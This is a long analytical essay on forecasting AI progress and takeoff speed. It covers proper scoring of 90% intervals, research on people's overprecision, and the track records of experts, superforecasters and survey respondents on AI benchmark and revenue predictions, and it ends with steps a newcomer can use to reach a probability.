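Suppose three people give 90% intervals for the arrival of an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for the automation of coding.

| 90% interval | Score if it arrives in 2030 | In 2033 | In 2040 |
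|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2031 | 3 | 43 | 183 |
| 2027 to 2037 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 2027 to 2067 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the milestone arrives in 2033, the narrow interval misses by two years and scores 3 + 20 × 2 = 43. That is slightly worse than the score of the 40-year interval, which includes its full width whatever the outcome.

The factor of 20 makes the score proper. If a forecaster moves the end of her interval one year later, she adds a point for certain but saves 20 points if the milestone arrives after that year. The extra year is worth adding if she thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so she should stop when 5% of her probability lies beyond the end. By the same reasoning, 5% should lie before the start, which leaves 90% inside.

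### The cost of the wrong width

We can use the log score to work out how much a forecaster loses by getting the width wrong. Suppose the right forecast of a date is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. She has the right centre but uses a standard deviation of sσ, so s is 2 if her forecast is twice too wide. For a continuous quantity such as a date, the score is the log of the probability density, meaning probability per year. If the outcome is a distance d from the centre, her score is

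−ln(sσ) − d²/(2s²σ²) − a constant

The average of d² is σ², whatever she forecasts, so her average score is

−ln(sσ) − 1/(2s²) − the same constant

Setting s to 1 gives the average score of the right forecast. The difference between the two is the cost of her mistake:

ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2

This is a case of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which Gneiting and Raftery link to the log score. The last column of the table makes the losses easier to read by converting them into the probability she typically gives the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the right forecast gives it.

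| Her spread | Cost | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the right one | 6.11 | 0.2% |
| Half | 0.81 | 45% |
| Right | 0 | 100% |
| Twice | 0.32 | 73% |
| Four times | 0.92 | 40% |
| Ten times | 1.81 | 16% |

Under the log score, the penalty for a forecast half as wide as it should be is about two and a half times the penalty for one twice as wide as it should be, and the difference grows quickly as the error gets bigger. So a forecaster who is scored this way and isn't sure how wide to make the forecast should err on the wide side.

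She shouldn't keep widening, though. Suppose she thinks the right standard deviation is either 5 or 20 years and has no idea which.

| Standard deviation she uses | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.06 |
| 10 years | 0.56 |
| 14.6 years | 0.38 |
| 20 years | 0.46 |
| 100 years | 1.81 |

The best single bell curve has a standard deviation of 14.6 years, somewhat above the midpoint of 12.5. The penalty for a standard deviation of 100 years is more than three times the penalty for one of 10.

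Widening a forecast is a poor substitute for correcting its centre. Suppose the right forecast is a normal distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, but a forecaster centres hers on 2050 with the same spread. Her expected log score is then 4.5 nats below that of the right forecast. If she keeps 2050 and widens her standard deviation to about 16 years, the best choice for that centre, the shortfall drops to 1.15. Moving the centre to 2035 and keeping the original spread would remove it. Widening is still her best option if she suspects that her centre is wrong but has no idea in which direction.

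The advice to err wide also depends on using the log score. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, the right 90% interval is about 33 years wide and has an average interval score of 41, where lower is better. An interval twice as wide averages 66 and one half as wide averages 63, so under this score being too narrow is slightly better than being too wide. The interval score's penalty for a miss grows in proportion to the distance, whereas the log score's penalty on a bell curve grows with the square of the distance.

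Bracher and colleagues give an example in which two such scores disagree. Two forecasts predict a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The actual number is 190. The forecast of 60 gets the better log score, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The forecast of 80 does better on a score that averages over many intervals, because it was closer. A hospital willing to accept a 5% chance of running short would have prepared 128 beds using the forecast of 80 and 118 using the forecast of 60.

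They suggest using the log score when a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm. Planning for an AI takeoff seems to fit that description, because a government that had treated a one-year takeoff as practically impossible might have no time to recover if one happened. The case for making intervals too wide rather than too narrow is weaker in ordinary business planning.

### How narrow people's intervals are

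In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy separate three things that psychologists have called overconfidence. People can overestimate how well they did, wrongly think they did better than others, or be too sure that they know the right answer, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for 90% intervals on questions such as the length of the Nile, and fewer than half of those intervals contain the right answer. People often underestimate their performance on easy tasks, but they seldom give intervals that are too wide. Asking the questions differently changes how much overprecision researchers find but doesn't reverse it.

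Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of just over 40 people. One group gave 95% intervals, and another gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The third chose among preset scales, which for a date ran from single years to centuries or more, and answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation.

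| What people gave | Intervals containing the answer |
|---|---|
| 95% interval | 43% |
| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% |
| Interval on a scale of their choice | 55% |

The last figure falls to 46% if we exclude the coarsest scale, which covered every possible answer. People who had to be 95% sure did no better than people who imagined chatting to a friend, and their intervals were not significantly wider.

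Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider each person's 95% intervals needed to be to contain 95% of the answers. The best-calibrated person needed intervals five times as wide, and the median was 17 times. If someone had guessed that the United States had 200 to 260 million people, an interval 17 times as wide would span about a billion people.

If people's errors had followed a bell curve, widening their intervals by a factor of about 3.5 would have raised the hit rate from 43% to 95%. The factor was much larger because some answers were wildly wrong. A forecaster who finds her intervals too narrow and widens them with a bell-curve formula may therefore still leave too little room for surprises.

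Experts also tend to make their intervals too narrow. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers who gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries, such as petroleum and banking. The intervals contained the answer between 38% and 58% of the time. Yaniv and Foster caution that the managers may still have known more than other people. An expert who makes smaller errors but also gives narrower intervals can have the same hit rate as a novice. *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* reports forecasts rather than answers to trivia questions. Software professionals gave ranges for the effort a project would take and were 90% sure or "almost sure" of them, but the ranges typically contained the actual effort 60–70% of the time.

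AI forecasters often compute an interval from a model instead of choosing its endpoints by intuition. This may reduce their overprecision, but they still choose the ranges of many inputs by judgement, as Davidson and Houlden did for r.

### Why the intervals stay narrow

People seem to know that their intervals are too narrow. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments on general-knowledge questions. According to Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), participants gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then estimated how often those intervals would contain the answer. Their estimates could be 50% or lower, and the true rate was lower still. The intervals hardly changed in width whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words, so people were very overconfident when judged against a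 90% standard and much less so against a 50% standard.

This suggests that much of the problem lies in judging how wide an interval must be to match a stated probability. When asked for a 90% interval, people give the sort of range they would normally give, though they themselves put its chance of containing the true value closer to 50%.

Yaniv and Foster think people usually give narrow ranges because they want to be informative. In a study published in 1995, they told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. About 90% preferred 140–150, although only 50–300 contained the right answer. Their paper *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

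The listeners' preference for the narrow answer is not obviously a mistake, even though that answer was wrong. If both estimates had been 90% intervals, 140–150 would have scored 10 + 20 × 9, or 190, which is better than the 250 for 50–300. If they had been 95% intervals, the penalty for a miss would have been 40 times its size, and the narrow answer would have scored 370, which is worse than 250. Which estimate is better depends on how sure the speaker claimed to be, and in everyday conversation speakers rarely give a number.

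The timing of rewards also encourages narrow answers. Listeners can judge immediately whether a forecast is informative, but they must wait to learn whether it was accurate. For AI takeoff the wait may last decades, so a forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates can benefit from it for most of a career.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that the conflict between being precise and being confident is worst for people who know little. Someone with moderate knowledge can usually find an answer that is precise enough to be useful and broad enough to be safe. With less knowledge, no such answer exists, and people often gave precise answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence, even though they were free to be as vague as they liked. When they could answer "don't know", many did so to escape the conflict.

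*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, uses the trade-off to argue that people who give narrow intervals aren't being irrational. It holds that they are making sensible guesses, from which we can infer little about how confident they really are. That may be a fair defense of people answering trivia questions, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a forecaster's 90% literally and plans for only a 10% chance that the outcome will fall outside the interval.

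Readers can misjudge wide intervals in the other direction. Rinne and Mazzocco gave 194 students the average yearly rainfall of imaginary towns, together with a prediction interval. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any year's total would be within 12 inches of that. The students estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The right answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%. Each student saw intervals at four levels, from 60% to 95%, all implying the same distribution. Students more often imagined a distribution that was too spread out or nearly flat when they saw the widest intervals. A forecaster who gives a 90% interval for AGI could reduce this problem by also giving a 50% interval.

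### Carlini's questions about AI

In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini put about 30 questions about the future of AI on his website. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini explains in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that he wanted people to make predictions that could turn out wrong, because many of those he met had been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

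In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined the replies the following February. The questions concerned 2027 and 2030, so it was too early to grade the replies, but he could already show that many would be wrong. One question asked what percentage of participants the best AI system would have beaten in a widely recognised programming contest. Readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that no percentage fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers had to be wrong whatever the result. Anyone could have avoided this by answering "0 to 100". By that February, OpenAI's o3 model had probably beaten more than 90% of participants.

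On one question this would prove little, because a well-calibrated group can share a mistake and miss together. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on all his questions. If at most about half the ranges can be right on each, the readers as a group can't reach 90% overall, whatever the outcomes. Carlini saw this overconfidence both in people who expected AGI soon and mass unemployment, and in people who thought language models would never be useful. Individual readers might still be well calibrated, and readers of one researcher's website may not be typical of people who forecast AI.

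His own forecast a month later was deliberately wide. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and better in ordinary ways. This forecast is still informative because it gives readers reason to prepare for both outcomes.

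### Ways to get better intervals

One remedy is to ask for each end of the interval separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes how Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some people gave a single range. Others gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, which also leaves 80% in between. According to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and the intervals between separate bounds contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman thought people who consider the bounds separately search their knowledge twice and so find more evidence.

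Teigen and Jørgensen also got wider intervals by asking separate "more than" and "less than" questions, and by asking for improbably high and low values. A forecaster working alone can ask which date would be surprisingly early for AGI, then separately ask which would be surprisingly late. But 57% is well short of 80%, and Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the improvement as slight. They also cite studies in which people became less overconfident after researchers told them to consider alternatives or things they didn't know.

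Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge developed a method that makes people consider every possibility. The researcher divides the whole range into bins and asks for the probability that the answer is in each, with a total of 100%. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term assigns probabilities in the same way. The researcher then calculates an interval from the probabilities. Haran and his colleagues had the same people use this method, give ordinary 90% intervals, and name one value with a 5% chance of being too high and another with a 5% chance of being too low. Intervals from the bins contained the answer significantly more often than intervals from either other method.

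Part of the gain may come from the bins themselves. Someone who sees bins running from 2027 to 2100 learns which dates the researcher takes seriously, and the researcher also has to choose a scale. Hu and Simmons question whether describing a whole distribution reduces overconfidence.

Another method uses the finding that people are better at judging an interval than at producing one for a set confidence level. Experts give realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then estimate how likely the interval is to contain the truth. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on Overcoming Bias, 80% intervals obtained this way contained the answer 68.1% of the time. That is an average overconfidence of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3), much less than in earlier studies. The participants and questions differed from Soll and Klayman's, so we can't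 conclude that this method is 11 points better than asking for separate bounds.

Telling people that they make their intervals too narrow helps much less. In an early study, students' 98% intervals missed the answer 42% of the time instead of 2%, and the intervals people gave stayed too narrow even after a warning. Yaniv and Foster reported that calibration training and similar methods had so far achieved relatively little.

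With feedback, a forecaster can quickly discover that her intervals are far too narrow. If her 90% intervals contain the answer only half the time, she should expect about five hits in ten questions. A well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer only about once in 600 sets of ten. Smaller errors are much harder to detect, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer about a quarter of the time, and it takes roughly a hundred questions to tell a hit rate of 80% from one of 90%.

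Forecasters can't get this feedback from takeoff itself in time to use it, so they have to practise on questions that resolve sooner. Carlini offered to email his readers every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers and show how they were holding up. But AI questions are not independent tests, because a single unexpected advance could push benchmark scores, company valuations and contest results outside a reader's intervals at once. Ten misses in the same year may therefore reflect one mistake about AI rather than ten intervals that were each too narrow.

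## How well non-experts and experts have predicted AI

Nobody can practise forecasting takeoff, but people have published forecasts about other aspects of AI for decades, many of which have now proved right or wrong. The forecasters include AI researchers, people who have forecast other subjects accurately, and people with neither advantage. How much we can learn about takeoff from their records depends on whether anyone can be an expert on it.

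### Whether takeoff can have experts

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines why some experts have excellent judgement and others don't. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked, but they agreed that skilled judgement needs two conditions. What people observe must be reliably linked to what happens next, and people must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies have both, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive.

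Long-term political forecasting lacks the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They think this is because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

Takeoff clearly fails the second condition, since nobody has seen one. Whether it fails the first is less clear. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, points out that long-run progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several areas of AI has been impressively regular, though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Forecasters could get good at extending such trends. But people who expect a fast takeoff think the trends will break when AI starts improving itself, while people who expect a gradual one mostly think they will continue. So the two sides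 disagree about the first condition, how regular the environment is.

Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an AI researcher learns within days or weeks whether a new training method works, but that feedback teaches her little about how fast research will go once AI does it. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem in forecasting catastrophes, where feedback is slow and short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

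An expert's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether a forecast is right. Kahneman and Klein say that people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. Someone who reads ten takeoff forecasts built on the same equation may therefore feel much surer than the evidence justifies.

### Old predictions about human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known early comparison of expert and non-expert predictions about AI. They analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, which suggested that knowing about AI didn't help people predict its arrival.

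That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each person had reached their prediction, where one possible answer was "expert authority". That answer seems to have covered both experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The 62 "experts" and 33 "non-experts" were therefore both mixtures of experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

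AI Impacts found clear differences when it grouped predictions of human-level AI by occupation. Researchers working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists' predictions were about as early as those of the general-AI researchers. Everyone else tended to expect it later. These differences don't show who was more accurate, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. They may reflect who chooses which job, since someone who expects general AI soon has more reason to work on it.

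Old predictions are a biased test because, until AGI arrives, the only predictions of its date that can fail are those that were too early. A prediction that AGI would arrive by 2000 has already failed, but a prediction that it will arrive in 2100 can't fail before then unless AGI comes first.

Some of these failures were forecasts of a fast takeoff. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge also said he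 would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that wider forecast could still prove right.

These misses are stronger evidence about timelines than about takeoff. Good and Vinge were wrong about when the process would begin, so nobody has been able to check how fast it would go. Good also claimed only that his date was more likely than not, and even a well-calibrated forecaster gets many predictions like that wrong.

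### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmark scores give much quicker feedback. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index ran a tournament with 100 questions about AI research. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the forecasters' average Brier score on resolved questions was 0.146. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat if most of the events don't happen. If one event in five happened, someone who said 20% every time would score 0.16.

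The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a more demanding test in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each year until 2025. The first results came in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
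| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters didn't expect it to reach 52% until 2025, but it got almost that far in the first year. Progress on the altered images was slower than they expected.

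More knowledge of AI might not have helped the forecasters. Steinhardt, who studies machine learning, had been surprised that they expected as much as 52% by 2025, and he said their predictions were better than his own would have been.

He did better the following year, with his own forecasts for June 2023. On MATH and MMLU, he and the Metaculus users were the most accurate, followed by AI experts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind's forecasters. But two questions are far too few for a reliable ranking, and by then everyone knew how badly the first year's forecasts had gone.

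### The 2022 tournament and its scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who summarised the results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields ranging from AI to nuclear weapons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

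By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
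| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as sceptical as Christiano had been in his bet with Yudkowsky. The experts gave the MMLU result 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is a Bayes factor of 3.5 in the experts' favour. The factors for the other three results are between 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplying all four gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real factor is probably much closer to that of a single question.

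Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain how the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI but matched them overall. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate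 on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The experts might have scored better overall in a tournament with more AI questions.

A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may come from effort, because the public only answered a survey, while the participants had four months to discuss and revise their forecasts. The gap is still the clearest difference between groups in the study, and it suggests that people with neither knowledge nor forecasting skill should be wary of relying on their own guesses.

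Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Kahneman and Klein would expect this when clues are weak, because a formula at least applies them consistently. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks.

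The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so knowing who had predicted 2024 best wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the participants' forecasts for 2100.

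### The expert panel

In 2025 the Institute began asking a standing panel for forecasts every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and about 60 superforecasters, and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. By the formula for pooled variance, the combined forecast would be only about 40% wider than a typical expert's own. Most of the forecasts were also for much less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

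The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey in April and May 2026 that allowed an unusually quick test of forecasts. It asked respondents to predict the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

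On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have answered after seeing the result.

The experts' median forecast implied 1.2 doublings between 20 April and the end of the year, or one every seven months. METR's main measure, the time horizon at 50% success, grew at about that rate before 2024. Since then it has doubled about every three months, and if the horizon at 80% success had grown at the same pace, it would have reached about 10 hours by year-end. The experts were therefore extrapolating a trend that seems to have been out of date, but many of them may still have thought there was a good chance that AI would complete much longer tasks.

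The panel's longer-range forecasts are even more cautious. The median expert expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so if the experts' median for 2026 is right, their median for 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. The median panelist may differ between questions, which could account for some of the mismatch, but a slowdown that large would need an explanation. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute takes recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

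Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In the 2026 survey their median dates were earlier than the experts', by two years for eight-hour tasks (2028) and by three years for AGI. Over nine months, their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 also rose about twice as much as the experts' did. Not all of them took part in 2022, but the change suggests that general forecasting skill includes noticing when a forecast has gone wrong.

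The panel's biggest questions will resolve less clearly. Its AGI question, for example, resolves when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists, so they are partly predicting their own future opinions.

### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest at the turn of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the Digest, forecast AI progress for the coming year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compares their median forecasts with the results.

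| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
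| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially compared with those of 2021, but the forecasters had some help. OpenAI's o3 model came out around the time of the survey and raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated some of the reference scores after the survey opened.

Epoch AI found the error on revenue the most striking, because the forecasters expected only about half of the actual $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion. This group expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, but underestimated how much people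 would pay for AI. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how much the public would worry about it.

Their SWE-bench forecast was too high, but faulty questions in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. An AI that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training, as the audit found some models had.

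The same fault accounts for part of one miss in *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for its first year. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028.

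The project deserves some credit for reporting that progress fell short of its scenario, since authors who grade their own work have an incentive to be generous. The scenario was faster than the team's own median forecasts, so falling behind it doesn't mean those medians were wrong. The team has since moved its dates earlier again, after METR's November estimate. But the first year was slower than the scenario described, whereas most of the superforecasters and experts in the earlier studies had expected too little progress. AI forecasts have therefore erred in both directions, and adjusting all of them towards faster progress would have made this one less accurate.

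### From benchmarks to takeoff

The best reason to trust some takeoff forecasts more than others would be that the people who made them had predicted recent progress better. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The year's results therefore give little reason to favor either group's timeline, with a Bayes factor close to 1.

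The two groups can agree about benchmarks because much of their disagreement is about what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's example, Lifland and Erdil may both expect scores to rise quickly, but Erdil thinks a high score is much weaker evidence that AI is close to replacing human workers. This matters for takeoff because an AI could beat human experts on RE-Bench, which tests AI on research tasks, without coming close to automating research. The RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike changing a system with millions of lines of code.

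The 2025 forecasters did well where they had a series of past scores to extend, and worse on revenue and public opinion, where they had less data. Takeoff speed depends on how much AI speeds up real research, and there is even less data on that. If forecasters can miss one year's revenue by a factor of two, we shouldn't expect them to predict the length of a takeoff much more accurately.

Forecasters may also become less accurate as questions become less familiar, and AI forecasters offer some evidence of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that AI systems match superforecasters on questions drawn from datasets, and that one now ranks above them on questions from prediction markets. But AI did significantly worse when the Institute tested it about a year earlier on conditional questions, which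 ask what will happen if something else happens first, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Takeoff forecasts are also conditional, because they ask how long the transition will take once AI matches people. Human forecasters may not lose accuracy for the same reasons, but nobody has tested them on takeoff, and the available records are mostly for ordinary questions.

Past accuracy is more useful for judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive than forecasts of what will happen afterward. Forecasters who gave the AI results of 2022 to 2025 about a 10% chance probably underestimated how fast AI was improving, and should have moved their dates for AGI earlier unless they had good reason to think benchmarks were misleading. To better test their views on what happens after AGI, forecasters could record now how much they expect AI to be speeding up research at the leading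 companies a year from now. METR has begun to estimate this speedup, but its ranges are still so wide that many conflicting forecasts would fit them.

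## How to set your confidence without expertise

Someone who can't judge the research on r, or tell which forecasters to trust, may still need a probability to plan with. She can build one from other people's work in six steps. She defines the milestone, finds two models that disagree, identifies the premise they disagree on, chooses a fallback estimate, allows for the chance that the model is wrong, and writes down in advance what would change her answer. Every step has a weakness, but by the end she will know which of her guesses the answer depends on.

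### A question with a date

"Will takeoff be fast?" is a poor question to start with, because people could still disagree about the answer after takeoff. Many questions that are more precise have no set date by which they will be answered. In October 2025, 240 forecasters on Metaculus estimated a median of 22 months between a weak form of AGI and the first "superintelligent oracle", with a range of 5 to 159 months. Nobody can score that forecast until weak AGI arrives, and the answer might take another 13 years after that.

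METR (2025) asked a better question in a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute: will effective compute grow, in any two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024? AI progress would have to run at three times its old pace for two years. The eight experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave it 8%.

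Effective compute, as used in *Bio Anchors*, counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Measuring it requires judging when two models perform equally well. At the rate Crox found, a factor of 10.7 a year, effective compute would grow about 1.5 million-fold in six years.

The most likely period for a "yes" is now 2027–2028. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace in both years, roughly the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic in November, they would contain four years' worth of progress, but a "yes" requires six. To reach six, the pace would have to rise further, for example to four times the 2018–2024 pace in 2028.

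The question is harder to check than it looks because it relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two very different models are equally valuable. Some participants also seem to have interpreted it differently. It has a deadline, which helps the newcomer, but it is slightly different from the question she cares about, since it measures the pace of AI progress, which is only a proxy for how long takeoff lasts.

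### Two models and the premise between them

The most important premise can be hard to spot in a single model, but comparing two models that disagree can help her find it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is on the fast side and covers both the automation of coding and what happens afterwards. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is on the slower side. Its 2032 date would probably be too late for a "yes" before 2029, though AI might triple the pace of progress before automating 99% of the research.

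The premise to examine is that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR, changing the parameter for this premise can move the AI Futures model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and favors estimating directly how much AI speeds up research. A newcomer can't resolve this, but she now knows that an early "yes" depends heavily on it.

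She can get a number from the fast side by combining two judgements. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. Allowing for delays, she might give a 50% chance that AI takes over AI research early enough to matter before 2029. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that automated research would then compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Multiplying the two gives 30%. This is rough because METR's question requires two years at that average pace, and the calculation leaves out other routes to a "yes".

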